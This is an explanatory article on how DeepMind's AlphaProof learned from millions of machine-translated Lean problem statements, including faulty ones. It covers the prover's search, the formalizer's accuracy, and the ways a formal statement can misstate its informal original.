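# How AlphaProof trained on millions of machine-translated and machine-generated mathematics problems, including faulty ones

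## What is AlphaProof, and why did it need so many formal problems?

AlphaProof is a program from Google DeepMind that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. It works in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language in which people or programs write statements and proofs. Lean checks the proofs mechanically. AlphaProof learned mostly by practice. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the translated statements, and the proofs it found became training material for later attempts. Some of the translations were faulty, and AlphaProof practised on those too.

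AlphaProof became known in July 2024 for its result at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the oldest and largest mathematics contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth seven points each. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. A second program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. The two programs earned full marks on the four problems they solved, for a combined silver-medal score of 28 out of 42, one point short of gold.

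The comparison with human contestants is loose. Students get two sessions of four and a half hours, while the programs needed minutes for one problem and up to three days for the others. When Wieser (2024) announced the result on the Lean community's chat server in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether a three-day solution can earn a silver medal, though he also congratulated the team on beating everything before it. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, so the score doesn't measure machine translation. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, using variations of the problems that it had generated itself.

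Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described AlphaProof's methods in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published on 12 November 2025. The field was moving quickly by then, and AlphaProof's training is now more interesting than its scores. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) cites a score of 99.6% on MiniF2F, a standard benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate problems, for Seed-Prover, a 2025 system built on a large language model.

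### What Lean checks

A short theorem from the official Lean textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, contains most of what a reader needs:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

The first line is the formal statement that, for any two propositions p and q, "p and q and p" follows from a proof of p (`hp`) and a proof of q (`hq`). The symbol ∧ means "and". The lines after `by` are tactics, each an instruction for one proof step.

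During a proof, Lean keeps a proof state, which lists the open goals and the hypotheses available for each. At the start, the only goal is p ∧ q ∧ p. The tactic `apply And.intro` splits it into two goals, p and q ∧ p. Then `exact hp` closes the first, because `hp` is a proof of p. The second `apply And.intro` splits q ∧ p into q and p, and the last two lines close those goals. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. If the second line had been `exact hq`, Lean would have returned an error, because `hq` is a proof of q, not p.

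Tactics can do much more than this. Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO takes real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues print in their supplement, has two main steps. The first applies a library theorem, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². The second proves the remaining polynomial inequality using `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for such inequalities, with a few hints about cubes like (a − b)³.

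Every Lean tactic, including `nlinarith`, must produce a proof term, which is a full derivation in Lean's core logic. A small program called the kernel only checks these terms. A bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system, according to the Lean reference manual. This is very convenient for machine learning, because a program can make millions of attempts without a human having to grade them.

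The software around the kernel can still accept invalid proofs. Kripner and Straka found some that the interface between their prover and Lean had accepted, so they now export every proof as standalone Lean code and verify it again. The manual's chapter on validating proofs groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs by someone trying to cheat, and recommends extra checks for them.

None of those checks covers what the statement means. The same chapter of the Lean manual treats whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means as separate questions. In its strictest procedure, a person writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool rebuilds the proof in isolation and compares what it proves with that file. Even then, the person may have written the wrong statement. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* point out that anyone can define some complicated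 statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, but the Riemann hypothesis will still be open. If a theorem isn't already stated in Lean's standard library, the remedy is for a human expert to read the statement.

The olympiad inequality has the same gap. The supplement gives its English wording in a comment above the Lean code, but Lean never compares the two. If a translator had typed "≤ 1" for "< 1", the code would state a weaker theorem than the comment, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

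A mistranslated problem is therefore still a valid exercise in Lean. It may have a proof or a disproof (a checked proof of the statement's negation), and a prover earns a reward for finding either one.

### How the prover learns

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The proof state replaces the board position, a tactic replaces a move, and Lean supplies the rules.

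Given a proof state, a neural network proposes tactics to try next (its policy) and estimates how promising the state is (its value). Hubert and colleagues list 3 billion parameters for the network. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives 30 billion, which does not match their table.

The network's first guess is often wrong, so a tree search explores many. NanoProof, an open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's, shows the steps. The tree begins as a single node, the theorem. In each round the search

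1. walks down from the root to a state that looks worth expanding,
2. asks the network for tactics there, runs them in Lean at once, and throws away those that cause errors,
3. adds the resulting states to the tree and passes the network's estimate of them back up the path, which changes where the next round goes.

AlphaProof samples six tactics at a time and can return to a state already in the search tree to sample new ones. Unlike a chess program, which has to commit to a move and then deal with the opponent's reply, a prover doesn't have to commit to any tactic until the tree contains a complete proof.

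The tree branches when several tactics are available in one state, and only one of them needs to lead to a proof. It also branches when one tactic splits a state into several goals, as `And.intro` did above, and then every goal needs a proof. The search can work on those goals separately and give more effort to the harder ones.

In theorem proving, the reward usually signals only whether a proof succeeded, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes. AlphaProof earned a reward for each statement it proved or disproved, but it also received a penalty for each step, according to *DeepMind's latest*, a 2025 Ars Technica article by Jacek Krywko. Kripner and Straka give the exact rule for NanoProof, r = −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree. The example theorem takes five tactics, but its tree is only three deep because `exact hp` finishes one branch while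 the other continues, so its reward is −3. The rule favours short proofs, and among those, ones that break a problem into independent parts. From any point in the proof, the value estimate likewise predicts how many steps remain on the longest unfinished branch.

NanoProof stores the states and tactics of every proof it finds in a replay buffer, a large pool of recent experience, and trains the network on samples from that pool. The network becomes more likely to propose tactics that worked in similar states, and its estimates of the remaining distance to a proof improve. The next searches therefore start from better guesses and prove harder theorems. A search that ends without a proof adds nothing to the pool, however long it ran.

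Google DeepMind describes the same cycle for AlphaProof, except that the program searches for disproofs as well as proofs, which matters when a problem is faulty. This was also useful at the olympiad, where some problems ask for an answer rather than a proof. For these, the system first generates candidate answers and then has to find out which one is right.

### Why human-written Lean was not enough

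The loop can't start with an untrained network, which almost never produces a valid tactic and so finds no proofs to learn from. AlphaProof's network was therefore first pre-trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). It was then briefly trained to imitate human proofs, using 300,000 state-tactic pairs from Mathlib, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic a human author used there.

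Mathlib is the library of formal mathematics that Lean's users build together. Kripner and Straka count more than 255,000 proofs and 124,000 definitions in it, and Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, credits 770 contributors. By the standards of formal mathematics that is enormous. For training a network it is small, and the settings that Hubert and colleagues report show how small:

| | Imitation of Mathlib | Main reinforcement learning |
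|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 500 | 1 million |
| Examples per step | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Examples in all (arithmetic) | about 2 million | about 4.1 billion |
| Pool of state-tactic pairs | 300,000 | 60 million in the replay buffer, plus the Mathlib pairs |

In the imitation stage, the network saw each Mathlib pair about seven times. In the main stage, Mathlib supplied 10% of the examples, and the rest came from AlphaProof's own proofs, stored in a buffer 200 times the size of the human-written set. If the main stage had used only the Mathlib pairs, the network would have seen each one more than 13,000 times and would have begun memorizing them long before that.

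Reinforcement learning can do without human proofs, but somebody has to supply the statements to prove. AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because every game of Go starts from the same empty board and the program plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. A theorem, by contrast, does not get harder. Once a prover can reliably prove it, the prover learns very little from proving it again. It learns nothing from a theorem far beyond its reach, because the search finds no proof. NanoProof's scheduler gives both kinds of theorem less weight for this reason. Useful practice comes from statements the prover can sometimes prove, and these change as the prover improves. A fixed collection therefore needs a great many statements at every level of difficulty to keep providing useful practice.

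Mathlib is also a poor fit because its theorems are building blocks for further mathematics, while olympiad problems are self-contained, use elementary concepts, and are meant to be hard. People have formalized few such problems by hand. MiniF2F, which draws on undergraduate courses as well as olympiads, has 488 problems, and researchers need those for testing.

Google DeepMind contrasts the "very limited amount" of human-written formal data with natural-language data that is orders of magnitude larger. Much of this larger supply can't be used in Lean as it stands, because Lean's kernel can't check informal proofs. But the training loop needs only the problem statements, which are usually much shorter than their proofs and so much easier to translate. The team fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate them into Lean.

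Kripner and Straka also used machine-translated statements to train NanoProof, a small imitation of AlphaProof. They had already prepared Mathlib's proofs for the imitation stage, but for reinforcement learning they took 96,967 machine-translated statements from a public dataset. NanoProof reached 50.8% on the MiniF2F test problems with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. AlphaProof trained on far more statements. According to Nature Asia (2025), it used 80 million, machine-translated from about a million original problems.

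## How did one million problems become 80 million formal statements?

Eighty million statements from one million problems is an average of 80 formal versions per problem. Google DeepMind put the number of informal problems at around one million in 2024, as did Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaProof's three project leaders, at a press briefing covered in Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). The 80 million figure is from the press release for the *Nature* article, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Both numbers are round, so the true average could easily be 70 or 90.

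The count was higher in July 2024, when people in Wieser's discussion thread were puzzling over how a million problems had become 100 million formal ones. It is unclear whether the team later dropped 20 million statements, trained again on a different set or rounded differently.

### The informal problems

The process started with problem statements in English. Hubert told reporters that they ranged in difficulty, and Google DeepMind says AlphaProof's training problems covered many topics. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* gives the range as middle-school mathematics to olympiad problems. The books, websites or datasets that supplied the statements could not be identified.

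Very few of the million problems can have come from the IMO. In Wieser's thread, Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, counted 392 past IMO problems, about 0.04% of a million. Other contests add many more, but a collection of this size must include many easier problems.

AlphaProof needed the easier material. According to *AlphaProof* (cnfjlhj, 2026), a prover trained only on Mathlib solved almost none of the IMO-style problems. The source is a set of notes in Chinese, written with the help of an AI tool, on a lecture Hubert gave about the system at Berkeley in 2025.

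### What the formalizer does

The formalizer is the version of Gemini that the team fine-tuned for translation, which means they continued its training on examples of that task. The examples were presumably pairs, each with an English problem and a checked Lean statement. It is unclear how many pairs the team used, who wrote them, and whether the formalizer improved in later rounds by learning from its own output. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues has tables of training settings for the prover but none for the formalizer. Google DeepMind credits nine people who "advised and contributed as Lean experts". They may well have written or checked translations, but the credit doesn't describe their tasks.

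Problem 1 of the 2024 IMO, which AlphaProof solved, shows what the job involves. It asks for every real number α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n. The brackets mean "round down to an integer". The answer is the even integers. People translated this problem for the contest, but a formalizer would face the same choices. Here are two ways to write it, with `sorry` as Lean's placeholder for a missing proof:

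```
theorem version_a :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋}
      = {α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, α = 2 * k} := by
  sorry

theorem version_b (α : ℝ) :
    (∀ n : ℕ, (n + 1 : ℤ) ∣
      ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), ⌊(i + 1) * α⌋)
      ↔ ∃ k : ℤ, α = 2 * k := by
  sorry
```

Version A states that the set of numbers with the required property equals the set of even integers. The mathematician Floris van Doorn suggested this form in the thread, and Wieser broadly confirmed it, except that the contest version left the answer blank. Version B takes a single α and states that it has the property exactly when it is an even integer. It also counts from zero, so every index shifts by one.

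The two theorems are equivalent, but they are different exercises for a prover. A proof of version A usually starts by turning the equality of sets into a claim about their members, a step version B doesn't need. The two sums also require different library lemmas.

Myers faced many such choices when he wrote formal statements for all the non-geometry problems on the 2024 shortlist. A translator has to pick the number types, decide which library definition matches an informal term, and choose whether to write a condition out in full or define it separately. When Myers also wrote the proof, he moved conditions into separate definitions because they were easier to work with. So the form of a statement can affect how hard it is to prove, even when its meaning stays the same.

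Many contest problems are also hard to translate because they ask for an answer instead of stating a claim. "Determine all α" becomes a theorem only when someone supplies the answer. At the 2024 contest, the team used Gemini to generate roughly 100 candidate answers per problem, then discarded those that were easy to disprove, according to *Alphaproof*, another set of notes on Hubert's lecture. For the million training problems, it is unclear whether the formalizer had the right answers, guessed them or skipped such problems. A wrong guess would make an otherwise good translation false.

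### What a translation had to pass

A translation is usable only if Lean can parse the statement, find each name and work out the type of each expression. Lean would reject a translation of version A that left out the rounding brackets, because the sum would then consist of real numbers where Lean expects integers. But as with the olympiad inequality earlier, Lean would accept a translation that changed the meaning, for instance by replacing "for every n" with "for some n". cnfjlhj describes such mistakes as the more dangerous kind, and points out that informal mathematics often leaves conditions and context unstated.

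A team building such a corpus can also check whether translations preserve the original meaning, for instance by asking another language model to compare the English with the Lean. It is unclear whether the AlphaProof team did this or removed duplicates. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* argues that the translations didn't have to be fully accurate, and Hubert made a similar point in *DeepMind’s latest*: "There are many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations."

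### Why so many versions of each problem?

The simplest explanation of the 80-fold growth is that the formalizer translated each problem many times. A language model chooses each piece of its output partly at random, so it may translate the same problem differently each time.

Another possible explanation is that the extra statements were mostly intermediate goals taken from formalized solutions, as the AI researcher Stanislas Polu suspected in 2024. Andy Jiang, who reported this guess in Wieser's thread, doubted it because most of the problems might not have come with full solutions. The team's own descriptions also count against it. Wieser wrote that AlphaProof trained on formal problem statements that were autoformalized from informal ones, and Google DeepMind also describes translating statements and doesn't mention solutions.

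The most specific account, in the lecture notes *Alphaproof*, describes a formalizer that generates hundreds of Lean "variants" of a problem, "close to the human problem". These variants are formal versions of training problems; AlphaProof generated its variants of the contest problems separately. *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of student slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, labels the step from one million to 80 million "syntactic, logical variations".

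If "close" and "logical" are accurate, some versions differed in meaning, not just wording. But one listener's notes and a label on a student slide are weak evidence. "Hundreds" also doesn't match an average of 80 per problem. One guess is that Lean rejected more than half of the translations, or that the team discarded many duplicates.

According to the notes, Hubert divided training problems into those that humans define and those that AlphaProof defines "around human mathematics". He put autoformalization in the second group, which suggests he saw the formalizer as a source of new problems as well as a translator.

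When translation is unreliable, translating a problem repeatedly gives more chances of a faithful version. A training set can keep all 80 candidates, so nobody has to pick out the right one. The different versions also add variety, as with versions A and B above, and a prover trained on several forms of the same mathematics should depend less on any one phrasing.

The main drawback of using many versions of each problem is the extra search. Hubert and colleagues list a starting allowance of 250 simulations, or rounds of search, per statement. One attempt at each of 80 million statements therefore takes 20 billion rounds, compared with 250 million for one version of each problem. Much of the extra search is nearly repetitive, since a prover that can handle one version of a problem can often handle another. Some versions are also faulty, and a prover surely learns less from 80 versions of one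 problem than from 80 different problems.

The number of formal versions may also have varied widely from problem to problem. A formalizer can only use concepts that Mathlib defines or that it defines itself, and both sets of lecture notes describe Mathlib's coverage of plane geometry as sparse. According to *Alphaproof*, the library lacked some of what was needed even for Problem 1 of the 2024 contest. An equation in whole numbers might have produced hundreds of usable versions and a geometry problem very few.

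### How accurate was the formalizer?

The supplement lists 100 problems that the team used for "internal benchmarking of auto-formalization". Fifty come from the IMO and fifty from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, all from even-numbered years. The IMO half contains 50 of the 72 problems set in even years from 2000 to 2022, leaving out the geometry. The supplement gives no scores for this benchmark.

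In its digest of the article by Hubert and colleagues, the AI education site DAIR.AI reports a pass@1 of 60% on "representative IMO problems", with 81.3% in algebra and 76.9% in number theory. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over the problems.

The digest doesn't identify the IMO problems, but the percentages fit the list in the supplement well. If the formalizer made one attempt at each of the 50 problems, then 60% is 30 correct translations, and the only whole numbers that match the other two scores are 13 out of 16 in algebra and 10 out of 13 in number theory. The formalizer would then have translated only 7 of the other 21 problems correctly (33%), and those 21 would be mostly combinatorics. This reconstruction doesn't hold if the team averaged over several attempts per problem.

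A bigger problem with the 60% figure is that it is unclear how anyone judged a translation correct. An expert could have read each one, a language model could have compared it with the English, or the team could have tried to prove it equivalent to a human-written Lean statement of the same problem. Such statements existed for at least some of the listed problems, since the supplement prints AlphaProof's proofs of three Putnam problems from the list, using statements from the public collection PutnamBench.

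These methods would not give the same score. A language model may miss the same subtlety that the formalizer missed, making the score too high, while a prover may fail to show that two equivalent statements are equivalent, making the score too low. Human reference statements are not fully reliable either. Myers warned that a formal statement without a proof has a significant chance of containing mistakes that working on a proof would have revealed.

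Accuracy across the 80 million statements could also be higher or lower than 60%. Fifty problems is a small sample, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Most of the million problems were probably simpler than IMO problems and so easier to translate. But Lean statements of many old IMO problems are public, so Gemini may have seen some of them.

### When more attempts don't help

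Even a perfectly measured pass@1 doesn't measure whether the formalizer fails on the same problems every time. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 60% chance of being faithful, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But if the formalizer always misreads a certain problem, every attempt fails, whether it makes five or 80.

The table compares three hypothetical formalizers, each with a pass@1 of 60%. It shows the share of problems that still have no faithful version after a given number of attempts.

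| Chance that an attempt is faithful | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every problem | 40% | 1% | practically 0% |
| 90% for half the problems, 30% for the other half | 40% | 8% | practically 0% |
| 100% for six problems in ten, 0% for the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% |

With 80 attempts at each of a million problems, each of the three formalizers would produce about 48 million faithful statements and 32 million unfaithful ones. The first two would produce at least one faithful statement for practically every problem. The third would produce none for 400,000 problems, no matter how many more attempts it made.

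AlphaProof's formalizer probably fell somewhere in between. If the digest's scores are right, its chance of success varied between problems, because it did much better on algebra than on average. At the reconstructed rate of 33% for the other problems, five independent attempts would all fail about 13% of the time. Attempts by one model are unlikely to be independent, though, because they share its training and tendencies.

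Problem 3 of the 2004 IMO, which is on the benchmark list, shows how such a habit could arise. It defines a hook as a certain shape made of six unit squares and asks which rectangles hooks can tile. People take for granted that the hooks line up with the grid of unit squares. Myers pointed out that a Lean proof has to establish this, and that formalizing the general theory of tilings he had in mind for it could take as much work as the rest of a large project he was planning. It would be easier to write a statement that places the hooks on grid squares from the start, but that statement would assume part of what a full solution must prove. A model that takes this shortcut once is likely to take it in most of its 80 attempts.

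Combinatorics has many problems like this, involving shapes, games and procedures that are easy to describe in English but awkward to define in Lean. One of the project's Lean experts said in Wieser's thread that such problems are very hard for humans to formalize too. AlphaProof was also much weaker at proving them. Hubert and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of formalized IMO problems, it solved only 20.3% in combinatorics at the largest computing budget, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. A shortage of faithfully formalized combinatorics problems in training might explain part of that gap, but the proofs may also be harder to find, and we can't separate the two causes using these scores.

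## In what ways can a formal statement be wrong?

If AlphaProof's training set held tens of millions of unfaithful statements, some would have been decent practice and others would have wasted search. Either a proof or a disproof earns a reward, so the effect of a faulty statement depends on which of the two exists and how much mathematics it takes to find it. (No statement has both, as long as Lean's logic is consistent.) Five kinds of fault cover most cases, though a single statement can have more than one.

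### True, but about something else

Suppose a problem asks for all integers x with 2x² − 5x + 2 = 0. The left side factors into (2x − 1)(x − 2), so the only integer solution is 2. A formalizer that types ℝ (the real numbers) for ℤ (the integers), and adjusts the answer to match, produces this:

```
theorem wrong_numbers (x : ℝ) :
    2 * x ^ 2 - 5 * x + 2 = 0 ↔ x = 2 ∨ x = 1 / 2 := by
  sorry
```

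The theorem is true, but it states a different problem from the intended one. Proving it takes about as much work as proving the intended theorem. The mistake is worse if the formalizer keeps the integer answer, x = 2. The statement is then false, because 1/2 is also a root.

A translation can also be true but leave out part of the problem. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) audited the MiniF2F benchmark in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* and found many such statements. In Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO, for example, students had to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality occurs, but MiniF2F's Lean statement covered only the inequality.

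### False

```
theorem false_case (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := by
  sorry
```

This looks like school algebra, but ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which have no negatives. In Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one always gives zero, as *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) explains. So 2 − 3 is 0, and with a = 2 and b = 3 the left side is 3 while the right side is 2. The statement has no proof, and its disproof needs only that one pair:

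```
theorem false_case_disproof : ¬ ∀ a b : ℕ, a - b + b = a := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 2 3) (by decide)
```

The line `intro h` assumes the claim for all a and b. The last line applies it to 2 and 3, and `decide` computes that the result is false. Once AlphaProof disproved a statement, its training schedule gave the statement a weight of zero.

Other disproofs take more work. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) includes two mistranslations of one school problem, both produced by Kimina-Autoformalizer, a specialized formalizer. The problem concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, … in which the sum Sₙ of the first n terms satisfies 2Sₙ/n + n = 2aₙ + 1. Students must prove that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning it grows by the same amount at every step. In one translation, the sum runs from a₀ to aₙ₋₁ instead of from a₁ to aₙ.

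Yu and colleagues call this version unprovable, and it is in fact false. A sequence that starts 0, 0, 1/2, 7/6 (counting from a₀) fits the shifted condition, but it grows by 1/2 from a₁ to a₂ and by 2/3 from a₂ to a₃. A full disproof takes more work, because it has to construct the whole infinite sequence and show that it satisfies the condition for every n.

People write false formal statements too. One MiniF2F problem is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 for any real number r with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3. The Lean version used Mathlib's general power function, which treats negative numbers as complex ones and then keeps only the real part of the result. Under this definition, the cube root of −8 is 1, not −2. A value of r near −143.6 then satisfies the condition, but r³ + 1/r³ is negative. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that a negative counterexample exists.

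Sometimes the fault is in the informal problem, since a faithful translation of a false problem is also false. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested formalizers on 227 statements from university textbooks and flagged 18 of the statements as false as written or missing context.

### Vacuous

```
theorem vacuous_case (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x > 0) (h₂ : x < 0) : x = 37 := by
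  linarith
```

No number is both positive and negative, so this theorem applies to no numbers. The tactic `linarith`, a procedure for linear inequalities, derives a contradiction from the two hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same proof would work if the conclusion were x = 38.

To disprove the statement, a prover would have to find a number that is positive, negative and different from 37. No such number exists, so a vacuous statement about all x can be proved but never disproved. A prover that looks for disproofs will therefore catch many false statements, but no vacuous ones. If the formalizer instead puts the same contradictory conditions into a claim of existence, such as "There is an x that is positive and negative", the statement is false and a prover can disprove it.

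Real contradictions are harder to see than this one. In the other translation that Yu and colleagues print, Kimina-Autoformalizer listed the conclusion, that the sequence is arithmetic, among the hypotheses. They correctly describe the statement as circular and technically provable, but it is also vacuous. It has the same shifted sum and also imposes the condition for n = 0, where Lean evaluates 0/0 as 0. That forces a₀ to be −1/2, and the conditions for n = 1 and n = 2 then give a₁ = −1/2 and a₂ = 0. No arithmetic sequence starts with these values, so the hypotheses contradict each other. Deleting the extra hypothesis would remove the circularity but leave a false statement.

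### Trivial

Problem 5 of the 1997 IMO asks for all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = yˣ. The answer is (1, 1), (16, 2) and (27, 3), and it takes some number theory to show that there are no others. A formalizer that doesn't know the answer might write that a set containing exactly the solutions exists:

```
theorem trivial_case :
    ∃ S : Set (ℕ × ℕ), ∀ x y : ℕ,
      (x, y) ∈ S ↔ 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ x ^ y ^ 2 = y ^ x :=
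  ⟨{p | 0 < p.1 ∧ 0 < p.2 ∧ p.1 ^ p.2 ^ 2 = p.2 ^ p.1},
    fun _ _ => Iff.rfl⟩
```

The last two lines are a complete proof, even though they don't find a single solution. They name the set of all pairs that solve the equation, and `Iff.rfl` confirms that a pair belongs to that set exactly when it solves the equation. The same trick works for every "find all" problem in this form, so such statements can always be proved and never disproved.

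This is hard to avoid without giving the answer away. The original MiniF2F included the three pairs in the statement, so the prover didn't have to find them. In their corrected, competition-style version, Ospanov and colleagues left the solution set blank for the prover to fill in. But a prover could fill the blank with "all pairs that solve the equation", and Lean would accept it. Someone still has to judge whether the set counts as an answer.

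Trivial statements also arise in cruder ways. Zhang and colleagues tested specialized formalizers and provers and found errors that included tautologies and statements in which the model had written `True` in place of a mathematical claim.

### Harder than intended

Imagine an exercise that asks students to check that every even number from 4 to 100 is the sum of two primes. A short table settles it. If the formalizer drops the upper limit, it gets

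```
theorem too_hard (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : 2 < n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q := by
  sorry
```

which is Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742. Nobody has a proof or a disproof. There may not even be one to find, because Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this strength contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

Most overly hard statements do have a proof, but one that is too difficult for the prover to find. The translation may drop a hypothesis that made the problem manageable, or define a simple figure in such general terms that the proof needs pages of preparation. A failed search does not show whether the statement was a conjecture, a sound but difficult problem, or a false statement with a well-hidden counterexample.

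### Why Lean divides by zero

Several of these faults arise because Lean is designed so that every function returns a value for every input of the right type. Ordinary mathematics leaves division by zero undefined, but Mathlib defines the result as 0. Lean users call such defaults "junk values". Mathlib also defines the square root of a negative real number as 0, the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix, and the sum of a divergent series as 0.

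Earlier versions of Lean avoided junk values, according to *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025). To divide, users had to supply a proof that the denominator was not zero. This caused technical problems whenever they rewrote an expression that such a proof depended on, so Lean's users now generally prefer junk values.

The defaults don't make Lean unsound. For example, its theorem that n/n = 1 for natural numbers requires that n is not zero. The defaults also can't change the meaning of a theorem whose statement doesn't involve them. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mentions only addition, powers and inequality. The theorem keeps its intended meaning however often its proof uses division.

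Lean's default values cause errors when they change the meaning of the statement itself. "There is a real number x with 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but provable in Lean with x = 0, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. Zhang and colleagues give a subtler case. A textbook states that a nonempty set of real matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook assumes that the matrices have inverses, but the Lean translation does not. The set containing only the zero matrix then satisfies every hypothesis, since Lean takes the zero matrix to be its own inverse, but it doesn't contain the identity. The translation is therefore false, yet one of the two language models judging it gave it 10 out of 10, as did one of the three human reviewers. The other two reviewers gave it 5 and 2.

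A default value can also weaken a true statement without anyone noticing. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) describes a lemma that compares the dimensions of two spaces. The Lean version used a function that returns 0 for every infinite-dimensional space, so it did not cover the infinite-dimensional cases in the informal lemma. It would still have passed a test for vacuous statements, because its hypotheses can hold. The fix was to measure dimensions differently.

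A reviewer therefore has to know the default of every function in a statement, which is hard. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists such hazards, but two of its entries are wrong. It gives the logarithm as 0 for all negative numbers and the arcsine as 0 outside the interval from −1 to 1. In Mathlib, the logarithm of a negative x is log |x|, and the arcsine is π/2 above 1 and −π/2 below −1.

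Some developers try to make their models avoid the problem. The prompt for *Hilbert* (2025), a system that breaks theorems into smaller goals, forbids subtraction and division of natural numbers in those goals unless the theorem itself requires them.

### When handling defaults is real work

A statement that involves a default is not necessarily faulty. In the first problem of the 2000 Putnam contest, positive numbers x₀, x₁, x₂, … add up to a fixed positive number A, and the task is to find which values the sum of their squares can take. The answer is every number strictly between 0 and A². The Lean statement, which Hubert and colleagues print with AlphaProof's proof, already includes this answer.

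In English, "add up to A" implies that the series converges. The Lean statement only equates Lean's infinite sum with A, and Lean defines that sum as 0 when a series diverges. AlphaProof's proof gets convergence in one line from the Mathlib theorem `tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable`. Since A is positive, the series can't diverge. A human solver would never need this step, but it is legitimate, and it makes the Lean statement faithful to the English.

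It works only because A is positive. If the translator had allowed A = 0, the English claim would still be true, because no positive numbers add up to 0 and no number lies strictly between 0 and 0. But the Lean claim would be false, because Lean gives the divergent series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … a sum of 0, while the squares of its terms add up to π²/6.

Later in the same proof, AlphaProof takes a shortcut that works only in Lean. It has to show that the sum of the squares is less than A², and it considers separately the case where that sum diverges. This case can't happen, and a careful human solution would explain why. AlphaProof instead uses the fact that Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0, which is less than A². The argument is valid and doesn't weaken the theorem.

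### How often are translations wrong?

Several groups have measured how often formal statements match their informal originals. None of their rates is AlphaProof's own.

| Audit | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ospanov and colleagues | MiniF2F's 488 Lean statements | manual review | over 300 corrected, 16 of them unprovable |
| Ospanov and colleagues | translations of MiniF2F's 244 test problems by Herald, a specialized formalizer | Lean experts | 62.7% faithful |
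| Ospanov and colleagues | translations of the same problems by Kimina-Autoformalizer | Lean experts | 90.6% faithful |
| Zhang and colleagues | 198 textbook translations that Lean accepted, by an agent built on GPT-5.2 | two language models, then three people for the 67 that the models rejected | at least 54 unfaithful (27%) |

The first row covers human errors, since people wrote MiniF2F's statements by hand, as *MiniF2F* (2021) describes. Most of their mistakes made problems easier. Ospanov and colleagues class 88 statements as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified, far more than the 16 that had no proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL proved 26 of the 36 excessively simplified statements in the validation half of the benchmark, but only 7 after the corrections. Google DeepMind had also corrected its own copy of the benchmark, removing all known false statements and strengthening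 many others to match the English, according to the description in Reservoir's *MiniF2F*.

Some of the 300 corrections are debatable. A 1990 contest problem asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions, and the original Lean statement included the hypotheses that the three denominators are not zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed these hypotheses because the contestants weren't given that help. But any contestant would take them for granted, because the fractions make no sense otherwise. Without the hypotheses, the prover has to work through three extra cases that exist only because Lean allows division by zero. Whether a statement is faithful is partly a matter of taste here, so different auditors would count different numbers of errors.

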